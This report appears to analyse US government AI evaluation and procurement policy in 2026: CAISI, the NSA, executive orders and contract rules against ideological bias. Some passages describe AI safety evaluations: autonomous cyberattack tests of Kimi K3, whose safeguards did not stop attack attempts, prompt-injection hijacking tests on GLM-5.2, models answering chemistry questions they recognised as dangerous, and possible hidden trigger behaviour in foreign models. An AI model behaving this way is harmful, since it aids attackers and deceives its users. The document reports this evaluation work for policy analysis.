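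NIST and CAISI can measure a model, publish the result and offer the method to anyone who wants it, but they cannot order the Pentagon or an intelligence agency to run a test, hand over data or stop using a system that performs badly. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, the centre leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also coordinates with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. CAISI could therefore help an army team decide how to measure the vehicle finder's recall, but leading a test on secret photographs of enemy positions is outside its stated role.

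### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers voluntarily let the centre evaluate models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. In November 2024 the centre formed a joint taskforce on such risks with the Pentagon (including the CDAO and the NSA), the Department of Energy and other agencies.

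Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025 and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, MeriTalk reported. He kept the voluntary tests. In May he had said that a company would still want somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The institute was renamed again in autumn 2026, after the September order that replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in government usage. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using "AI" in December.

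The centre is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It has also had trouble keeping a director. A new one lost the job within days in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and it had not resumed publishing them by early November.

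Partnerships help the budget cover more testing. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, the company Scale AI built DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale kept the questions secret. It also sells testing services, so it stands to gain if the government orders more of them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST has its own project for withholding test data, the AI Technology Evaluation.

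### The Kimi K3 assessment

Most of CAISI's published evaluations of individual models cover Chinese models. In 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek's models and, in November, Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone with enough computing power run it.

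CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the release, and updated it on 12 August. It covers only the model's ability to attack computer systems. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only a few evaluations, and they reported two in detail.

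The first was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each one, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test awards credit for milestones, from crashing the program up to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks in June. Kimi K3 did not reach the top milestone in any of its 41 attempts, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

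The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text it reads or writes).

| Result on "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
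| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. They also noted that the exercise was easier than a real attack because nobody defended the network, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the designers had made sure that a route existed.

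To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results. The probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring one should solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). The method assumes that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for every model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was also less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

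### What a Pentagon buyer could conclude

An army cyber unit that wants a model to search its own networks for weaknesses would probably not choose a Chinese one, but it could still use the assessment. The assessment shows that Kimi K3 is worse at this kind of work than the leading American models. It also shows that once the weights are public, a modestly equipped attacker could use the model against a badly defended military contractor, so the unit should check for such attacks.

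The unit could not assume that the American models it received would match their test scores, because the testers had switched off system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to find out the most the models could do. The versions on sale have the safeguards on and might refuse to probe a network even for its owner. The unit would have to negotiate for a different configuration and test that.

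The number of trials is also small. For one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. No successes in 41 attempts is stronger evidence, but a model that succeeded 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of scoring zero. All 41 vulnerabilities come from one piece of software, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on other targets, such as a radio or a logistics database.

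Even the choice of test set-up can change a score. CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, give or take 0.9 points. Two weeks later the joint assessment reported 24% for the same model, without explaining the difference. The gap does not affect the ranking, but if a contract required at least 23%, the model would fail on the first score and pass on the second.

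The GLM-5.2 report is much fuller, at 21 pages, and shows how buyers benefit from tests that developers have not seen. On a well-known public programming test, GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the problems and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

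CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When an automated system searched for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. In another test, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose. Testing only the openly malicious requests would therefore have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

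None of these tests measures whether a model summarises secret intelligence reports accurately, or whether analysts notice its mistakes. They may also miss deliberate traps. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model could, for example, write sound code except when a prompt mentions a particular weapon, and no general test would include that prompt.

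Speed is also a problem for a department that wants new models within 30 days of release. The narrow Kimi K3 assessment took a week. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after that model's release, but NIST didn't publish it until day 31. It is also unclear whether buyers have used any of this work. In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the Wilson Center (2026) found no public record, as of late August, of how agencies use CAISI's findings in procurement.

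### The NSA as tester and National Manager

The NSA came to AI testing through its work on computer security. In September 2023 it announced an AI Security Center, part of the office through which it works with defence contractors and technology companies. The centre advises on protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and deception, and in April 2024 it published guidance with allied agencies on deploying them securely. NSM-25 then directed the centre to develop, in coordination with the civilian AI Safety Institute, rapid classified tests of whether AI models could assist cyberattacks. The institute was the NSA's named partner until Trump rescinded the memorandum.

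The NSA's director also has a broader role as National Manager for national security systems. Trump redefined this role on 12 June 2026 in NSPM-12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), which replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 memorandum. The director advises the Committee on National Security Systems, assesses these systems' security across the government, and runs a technical centre to evaluate and certify their security. Trump did not specify whether the AI Security Center would take part in that work.

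NSPM-12 strengthened the committee more than the NSA director. Under the 2022 memorandum, the director, as National Manager, could issue standing orders to agencies, called binding operational directives. The committee now decides which of these to keep and moves them into its own directives. The director is then to withdraw the originals as appropriate. The director can still issue emergency directives, including for systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. The NSA will probably influence the standing rules because it supplies the committee's permanent staff, but its director is only one of four members.

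These powers concern security. If the NSA suspected that a foreign service had poisoned the vehicle finder's training data, and the threat was substantial, the director could order an agency to disconnect the software. If the finder missed trucks after snowfall, NSPM-12 would give the director no power to intervene. The memorandum contains no tests of how well an AI system works, and the NSA depends on its separate task under NSPM-11 for those.

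NSPM-12 also gave NIST some influence over national security systems, which must provide at least the protection that NIST's cybersecurity standards require, unless the committee decides otherwise. A future NIST standard on protecting AI servers could therefore bind the intelligence agencies by default, even though NIST cannot give them orders. NIST's guidance on measuring a model's accuracy would not bind them in this way.

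### The June order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

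The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The government and the company then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospital or power grid operators can use the model to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Trump expressly ruled out a licence or any other compulsory approval.

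The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the three agencies to consult several officials on the benchmarks and the framework, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. NIST is not on the list of officials for the NSA's director to consult when deciding whether a model is covered.

Lawyers differed on how much this left for CAISI, the civilian centre. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release, but that description overlooks CAISI's agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the new process might build on CAISI's evaluations, because so much of the government's expertise is there. That is plausible, since CAISI already has working relations with the companies and experience with tests like ExploitBench. Outsiders could not check, because the White House finished the framework in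 August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

| Document | Role of NIST and CAISI | Role of the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, July 2025 | CAISI advises on the IC Standard; NIST collaborates on the Pentagon's Responsible AI documents | None named in these two recommendations |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | NIST's director advises on classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework | Helps to build both; its director decides which models are covered |
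| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | None named | Writes standard test methods with ODNI |
| NSPM-12, 12 June 2026 | NIST's cybersecurity standards are the default minimum | Its director assesses security and can issue emergency directives |

Within a year, responsibility for testing moved towards the NSA. The June order is a slight exception, because it keeps a role for NIST in measuring how dangerous a model could be, though that is separate from testing whether an agency's own system does its job. Under NSPM-11, the NSA may ask CAISI to help with the second kind of testing, which is still part of CAISI's mission, but it does not have to.

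### Civilian or in-house testing

The best reason for an intelligence agency to test in-house is access, because its users and missions may both be secret. NSA testers can check a translation model on real intercepted messages and watch analysts work with the results. A civilian team would have to invent messages, which might lack the slang, static and half-finished sentences that cause most of the errors. The NSA also knows more than NIST can publish about how foreign services attack American systems.

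In-house testers may also find it easier to get an agency to act on their results. A failed test inside an agency can go straight to the official who authorises the software, whereas CAISI can only publish a bad score, which buyers may not notice. Leaving the work with CAISI would not guarantee independence either. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted by ABC News feared officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

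The case against NSA testing rests partly on conflicts of interest. The NSA uses AI as well as testing it, and reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos. An agency that has built its work around a model has reason to be lenient when it tests the next version. The NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it could be tempted to keep quiet about a flaw in a model that its targets use. A civilian agency running the same model would then remain exposed.

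The government can reduce the first conflict by separating testers from the officials who buy or deploy the systems. The Pentagon's operational test director, for example, does not answer to the officials who buy weapons. The NSA could similarly put its AI testers under a leader with no responsibility for deployment. NSPM-11 does not require this separation.

The loss of publication is harder to repair. Anyone can compare CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2 and ask why they differ, because both are public. If the NSA produced two inconsistent scores in classified reports, only people with clearance and a reason to read both would notice. Published methods also let outsiders find mistakes in the tests. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complains that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by companies or by assessors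 the companies choose. Classifying government tests would leave the public with even less evidence to check those claims against.

Civilian agencies would also lose a shared method. The Department of Homeland Security and an intelligence agency might both buy the same language model, one to answer travellers' questions and the other to sort intercepted messages. Both need to know how easily hidden instructions can hijack it. If only the intelligence agency may see the standard test, the department has to pay for another, and nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the test. The Pentagon would have the same problem when using other agencies' assessments, which section 1533 requires it to have procedures for.

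Separating test methods from test data would resolve much of this conflict. CAISI already does this with its private tests. For its hijacking test, it published how the test works and how it scores the results, but kept the test itself private. The NSA and ODNI could likewise publish their procedures, scoring rules and required numbers of trials while keeping the intercepted messages secret. Some procedures would have to stay classified because they would reveal too much about a mission, but a test of whether a chatbot obeys instructions hidden in an email would rarely need to be. Once procedures are public, civilian agencies could run them on their own data, and suppliers could prepare for them without seeing the questions.

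## How the rule against ideological bias reached Pentagon contracts

The Action Plan of July 2025 also recommends new purchasing guidelines, according to AGORA's copy of the text. Under these, the government would contract only with developers of frontier language models who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The recommendation reached the Pentagon's contracting offices on 20 October 2026, through an executive order and an OMB memorandum. Of the plan's recommendations on how the Pentagon judges its AI, this one has the most complete public record.

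The words "top-down" create a problem for testers. Top-down bias is presumably something a developer imposes, but a model can also pick up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it. Testing the model's answers may detect a slant but cannot show whether a developer imposed it. The plan recommends that CAISI test how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, but for American models it recommends only a condition on contracts.

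### The order and its two principles

President Trump turned the recommendation into an order on the day the plan came out. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers every large language model that an agency buys, including those that are not at the frontier. Agencies may buy only models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

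- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

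Trump gave three examples of what had gone wrong. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A tester can check the first, a factual error, against the historical record, and can measure the second, unequal treatment, by counting refusals of matching requests. The third is a moral judgement, so neither method can settle whether it is wrong. The first two examples also involve images, although the order defines a language model as one that generates natural-language responses.

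The order left companies considerable room. It required OMB's guidance to allow for technical limits, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). A company that built in a partisan judgement and disclosed it could therefore satisfy the second half of the neutrality principle, though perhaps not the first. But the order also required vendors to pay for removing a model if an agency ended the contract because the vendor had broken its terms and not corrected the fault in a reasonable time.

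### What OMB told agencies to collect

OMB's director issued the guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04; Vought, 2025) repeats the order's two principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". Without the phrase, the principle reads as more even-handed, but the phrase remains in the order, which outranks the memorandum.

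The larger change was in how an agency finds out whether a model complies. Vought told agencies to obtain "sufficient information from the vendor", and set two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, agencies must ask for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model card, system card or data card, with a summary of training, risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

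An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. This enhanced level can include the system prompt, the content filters, any training done abroad, any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. The test results are the only item on either list that directly concerns political slant in the model's answers, and an agency can buy a model without asking for them. A law-firm article carried by Mondaq summarises the change in its title, *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

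The memorandum also made the requirements easier to enforce by saying that agencies should write them into contracts as "material" to eligibility and payment. Agencies can then terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and create a process for staff to report biased answers. They need to add the terms to existing contracts only as far as practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

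### How far the rule covers national security systems

Trump had asked OMB for exceptions "as appropriate" for language models in national security systems. Vought exempted these systems altogether, but encouraged agencies to apply the memorandum to them "to the extent practicable". An intelligence agency that buys a language model to summarise intercepted messages on a classified network therefore does not have to follow the rule. The memorandum otherwise covers the military departments, so the Pentagon must follow it when buying a chatbot to answer questions about pay.

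Two other documents partly fill the gap. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and directed the CDAO to develop benchmarks for objectivity as a buying criterion. The Department of War sent the strategy to its senior leaders, combatant commands and defence agencies, so the criterion appears to cover classified uses too. In a speech on 12 January, quoted in a law firm's post on LexBlog, Hegseth defined responsible AI at the department as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern it. Since June, NSPM-11 has also prohibited agencies across the national security enterprise from using AI to embed ideological bias.

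An intelligence office can therefore be exempt from OMB's paperwork requirements and still be under a presidential instruction to avoid ideological bias. Of these documents, only Hegseth's strategy called for a way to measure that bias. A benchmark is a better basis for a decision than a vendor's marketing material if its developers can define an objective answer.

### The Pentagon's three templates

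The Pentagon issued its guidance on OMB's rule more than seven months after the March deadline. John Tenaglia, the department's principal director for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, sent a memorandum to the military departments, several commands and the defence agencies. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, he noted that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. But he described the accompanying templates as "adaptable", and each part of the department may tailor them to the context and risk of a purchase. Harper reports no separate rule for national security systems, so OMB's exemption presumably still applies.

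The first of the three attachments is a short memorandum form on which the office that needs the product selects the transparency requirements. The second contains standard wording for the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, and specifies what evidence they should submit. The third contains wording that can go into the contract's description of the work.

Suppose an army public affairs office wants a language model to summarise the morning's news and draft answers to questions from the public. The system is unclassified and does routine work, so OMB's rule applies. The office could choose the minimum level on the form and receive a usage policy, a model card, a user guide and an address for complaints. Because a slanted summary could embarrass the army, the office also asks for the system prompt and the vendor's bias tests.

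Suppose two companies answer the solicitation. One developed its own model and submits the results of 1,000 test questions on political topics. The other resells somebody else's model and can supply only the developer's model card. Under the Pentagon's guidance, the amount of information "will vary" with a contractor's place in the supply chain. The office must obtain "sufficient" information from the winner, but OMB did not define "sufficient" or set a minimum score, so the office could either reject the reseller for lack of evidence or accept the model card.

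The office chooses the developer and puts the principles into the contract. Three months later, an officer complains that the summaries call one party's defence proposals "plans" and the other's "schemes". The office asks the company to correct the fault, and the company replies that the officer picked four bad examples out of 2,000 summaries. If the officer has found a consistent pattern, the company has broken a material term. Otherwise, the office has no good reason to withhold payment. Somebody now has to measure the model, but Harper describes no method for doing so in the three attachments.

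Other agencies' clauses are more specific. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, also applies to the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. It exempts national security systems, using OMB's wording, and excludes the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's laboratories. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, issued its own clause in the autumn (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

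| | Pentagon templates | Energy Department clause | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The two principles | The two principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Evidence | Vendor's documents, at a level the buying office selects | Vendor's documents and bias tests | Vendor's documents on request; the government may run automated assessments |
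| Repeat tests | Up to each office | Yearly, or as the government specifies | At the government's discretion |
| If the model fails | Termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct it, under OMB's guidance | Time to correct, then withheld payment, suspension or termination | Suspension at any time |

The Energy Department's wording is the most useful to a tester. Its clause prohibits a model from systematically favouring or disfavouring a party, ideology or viewpoint "in its default behavior". A tester can count how often this happens without knowing what the developer intended. The clause also requires advance notice of material changes, because a vendor may update its model several times between yearly tests.

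GSA moved in the opposite direction from the Pentagon, removing the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of its clause. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, the day before Tenaglia sent out templates for enforcing those principles. According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when she saw the change and thought it showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". But GSA kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term with no obvious boundary.

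### Vendors' documents and tests of the model

A vendor's documents can show which tests the company ran and what it intended. Intent matters because the neutrality principle prohibits judgements that developers encode on purpose. If a system prompt told the model to avoid criticising one party, the office would have strong evidence of a violation before testing the model. But a system prompt with no such instruction does not prove that the model's answers are balanced, because training also shapes them.

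The quality of the documents varies widely. Hickok (2026) found in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card. In the model card it published later, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about its efforts to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". OMB set no minimum level of detail, so even a card like that could meet the basic requirement. Hickok's main objection is that vendors evaluate themselves, although OMB had called for independent evaluation in an earlier memorandum on buying AI.

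Truth-seeking is the easier principle to measure. The public affairs office could write 500 questions with well-documented answers and 100 on which the evidence is incomplete. If the model answers 460 of the first group correctly, its accuracy is 92%, and if it admits uncertainty on 70 of the second group, it meets that part of the principle 70% of the time. A tester can check whether an answer is right without knowing how the model produced it. Hickok therefore goes too far in doubting that the principle makes sense on the grounds that language models reproduce patterns in their training data and have no mechanism for determining facts.

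OMB and the Energy Department both suggest testing neutrality with pairs of prompts. A tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for a speech supporting the Democrats' shipbuilding bill and one for a speech supporting the Republicans', and compares the results. In a hypothetical test of 200 pairs, graders from both parties judge whether the model helped one side more readily or argued its case better. They find no difference in 140 pairs. In the other 60, the model favoured one party 42 times and the other 18 times.

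If the model had no overall lean, each of those 60 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur only about three times in 1,000. A 42 to 18 split would therefore give the office good evidence of a lean. A split of 33 to 27 would be little evidence of one, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about half the time. These probabilities hold only if the pairs are independent, as with the drone's test flights.

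This test would show that the model treats matching requests on these topics unequally on average, as judged by these graders. It would not show that the developer intended the difference. It also would not settle the officer's complaint, because writing speeches is a different task from summarising news. To test the use that the army is paying for, the office could take 200 real articles, swap the names of the parties in a copy of each, and check whether the summaries change in tone.

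Even with a well-designed test, the office must decide how much bias is too much. In the speech test, the model favoured one party in 24 more pairs than it favoured the other, or 12% of the total. A contract could set the limit at 5% or 15%, and neither the order nor M-26-04 contains a reason to choose one over the other.

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose one prompt asks why a bomber programme came in under budget, and the paired prompt asks why it went over. If auditors found that it went over, a truthful model should correct the first user and answer the second, but a simple count would record this as bias. Testers can exclude pairs that have a factual answer, but the parties disagree about which questions have one. For example, a soldier might ask whether promotion rates differ between racial groups, and why. The rates are on record, but explaining them may involve "systemic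 racism" or "unconscious bias", which the order lists as concepts of a destructive ideology.

### Whether the rule helps

Trump justified the rule in the order by arguing that built-in ideologies and social agendas can "distort the quality and accuracy" of a model's output. A model that alters historical facts to suit an ideology is defective, and an intelligence analyst may not notice the defect. Public trust is another reason for the rule, because people of every political persuasion pay for the government's AI and are subject to decisions made with it. The order also applies only to what the government buys, so companies remain free to sell other models to the public.

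Several critics of the rule accept its aims but object to its vague standard. Hickok calls the principles "great" aims, and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should evaluate models for bias. But McSherry worried that officials could label whatever they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with a company on those grounds. Her group and three others had asked GSA in August to remove the principles as ill-defined, according to EPIC (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had concerns about GSA's draft, and that the principles were among the industry's main complaints.

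Without an agreed measure, a vendor's safest course is to find out what the current administration considers neutral and train its model to match. The next administration could apply the same words in the opposite direction, forcing the vendor to retrain. Critics have some reason to expect one-sided enforcement, because the order names only ideologies that the president opposes. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Supporters can answer that OMB's version names no ideology, and that a vague rule that leaves vendors some discretion is less dangerous than an official list of correct opinions.

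The treatment of Grok is one test of whether the administration applies the rule evenly. A coalition that includes Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that buying the model violated the president's order. It cited answers in which Grok promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and expressed scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. The Department of War nevertheless offers a government version on GenAI.mil. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found in March 2026 that the administration had taken no such action.

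These examples give the Pentagon a reason to test its version of Grok, ideally with the same questions it puts to every other model on the platform. They do not prove that this version is biased, because it may differ from the public one, and a few bad answers do not show how often a model gives them. If the department has already run such tests, it could answer the charge of favouritism by publishing the scores.

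Officials could use a bias clause for political ends, because it gives them one more ground for ending a contract. Political retaliation against a supplier was already at issue in the Anthropic case, where one court found it and another did not. A vendor accused under a bias clause would struggle to prove its innocence without a test that both sides had accepted in advance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of the groups that had written to GSA, thought GSA's shorter clause left less opportunity for "political weaponization" but still gave an official some room to pressure a vendor.

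The Pentagon could reduce the risk by settling its test method before it sees any bids. It could give every vendor the same kinds of prompt pairs, use graders from both parties, and publish the scoring rules and the limit but not the questions. This wouldn't produce a definition of neutrality that everyone accepts, but each vendor could see that the department had judged its competitors in the same way. The department and ODNI have asked companies to propose a shared test system with government-defined benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. The system is supposed to make tests reproducible and independent of any vendor, so the department could use it to run prompt pairs alongside accuracy tests.

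## What had been delivered by December 2026

Outsiders can follow the rule against ideological bias from the Action Plan to the Pentagon's contract templates. Most other orders on AI testing have left a much fainter public trail. The table gives the status of the main ones on 5 December 2026, using three labels:

- Issued: the responsible office has released the document or sent it to the people who must follow it.
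- Reported in progress: officials or auditors have described work on it.
- Nothing public found: searches by name turned up neither a text nor an official statement that it exists.

| Order | Origin | Due | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon purchasing rules against biased language models | OMB memorandum, December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | Issued on 20 October 2026 |
| Refined Responsible AI and generative AI toolkits | Action Plan, July 2025 | None | Reported in progress |
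| IC Standard on AI Assurance | Action Plan, July 2025 | None | Nothing public found under this name; ODNI was drafting AI standards in March 2026 |
| Risk-based testing standards for intelligence agencies | Section 6603, December 2025 | None | Nothing public found under this name; the same ODNI drafting may cover them |
| Team to assess the Pentagon's AI models | Section 1533, December 2025 | 1 June 2026 | Nothing public found |
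| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | NSPM-11, June 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Nothing public found |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 | Nothing public found |
| Classified annex | NSPM-11 | 3 September 2026 | Nothing public found, as one would expect |
| AI test range | NSPM-11 | None for the range; 3 September 2026 for the roadmap that should include it | Nothing public found |
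| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 | Nothing public found |
| Standard TEVV methods | NSPM-11 | 3 October 2026 | Nothing public found |

### How much silence reveals

An office can finish a document without publishing it, as the White House did in August with its framework for testing frontier models. How much an outsider can infer when a document hasn't been published therefore depends on whether it would normally be public.

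Public silence doesn't show whether the classified annex was delivered, and it is only weak evidence about the joint strategy and the TEVV methods, because the White House reviews both before publication. The NSA and ODNI could have delivered the methods on time, and the science adviser could still be reading them. The Pentagon and ODNI have at least begun related work by asking companies to propose a shared test system.

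The directive on autonomous weapons is a different case, because the Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions. Tan still treated the new revision as a future event on 24 July, and the lack of a new text three months after the deadline is fairly good evidence that the revision is late. A delay would not be surprising, because the Pentagon's normal process takes 160 working days. It would have ended in January 2027 even if it had started with a finished draft on the day Trump signed NSPM-11.

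Congress may also have given the department a reason to wait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to revise the same directive to cover mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change". If the bill passes, a revision issued in September would need rewriting within months.

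The section 1533 team may exist without any public announcement. If the Pentagon met the June deadline, its briefing to the defence committees was due by about 1 July.

### A new instruction on software

The Pentagon issued one binding rule on AI testing in this period, although none of the orders in the table called for it. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The 37-page document covers how the department modernises, manages and reuses software, and includes rules for AI.

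Each part of the department must identify the risks of every AI-enabled capability in its particular use and decide how to reduce them. It must verify that the system's performance benchmarks are sufficient before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards. For the vehicle finder, the army would have to choose a benchmark such as recall, show that 75% is enough for the mission, and keep measuring it after the snow falls. Harper mentions no exception for generative AI, so the rule appears to cover the chatbots that the operational test manual leaves out. But each service chooses its own benchmarks, so the army could require 85% recall and the navy 60% for the same software.

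The instruction also requires developers to treat code written with AI's help as "unverified input", put it through the same security tests as other code, and record which models and significant datasets they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Davies also called for tools that can flag "unintended bias" in AI systems, so at least one binding document still addressed bias nearly eight months after Hegseth wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion had no place in the department.

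### ODNI's framework of March 2026

The clearest public sign of work on the intelligence agencies' standards came in March 2026, when an ODNI official told reporters, on condition of anonymity, that the office was developing an AI policy framework and accompanying standards. Defense One described them as part of a wider effort to modernise cybersecurity and information technology, and as a way to speed up the adoption of AI "for cybersecurity and other tech tools".

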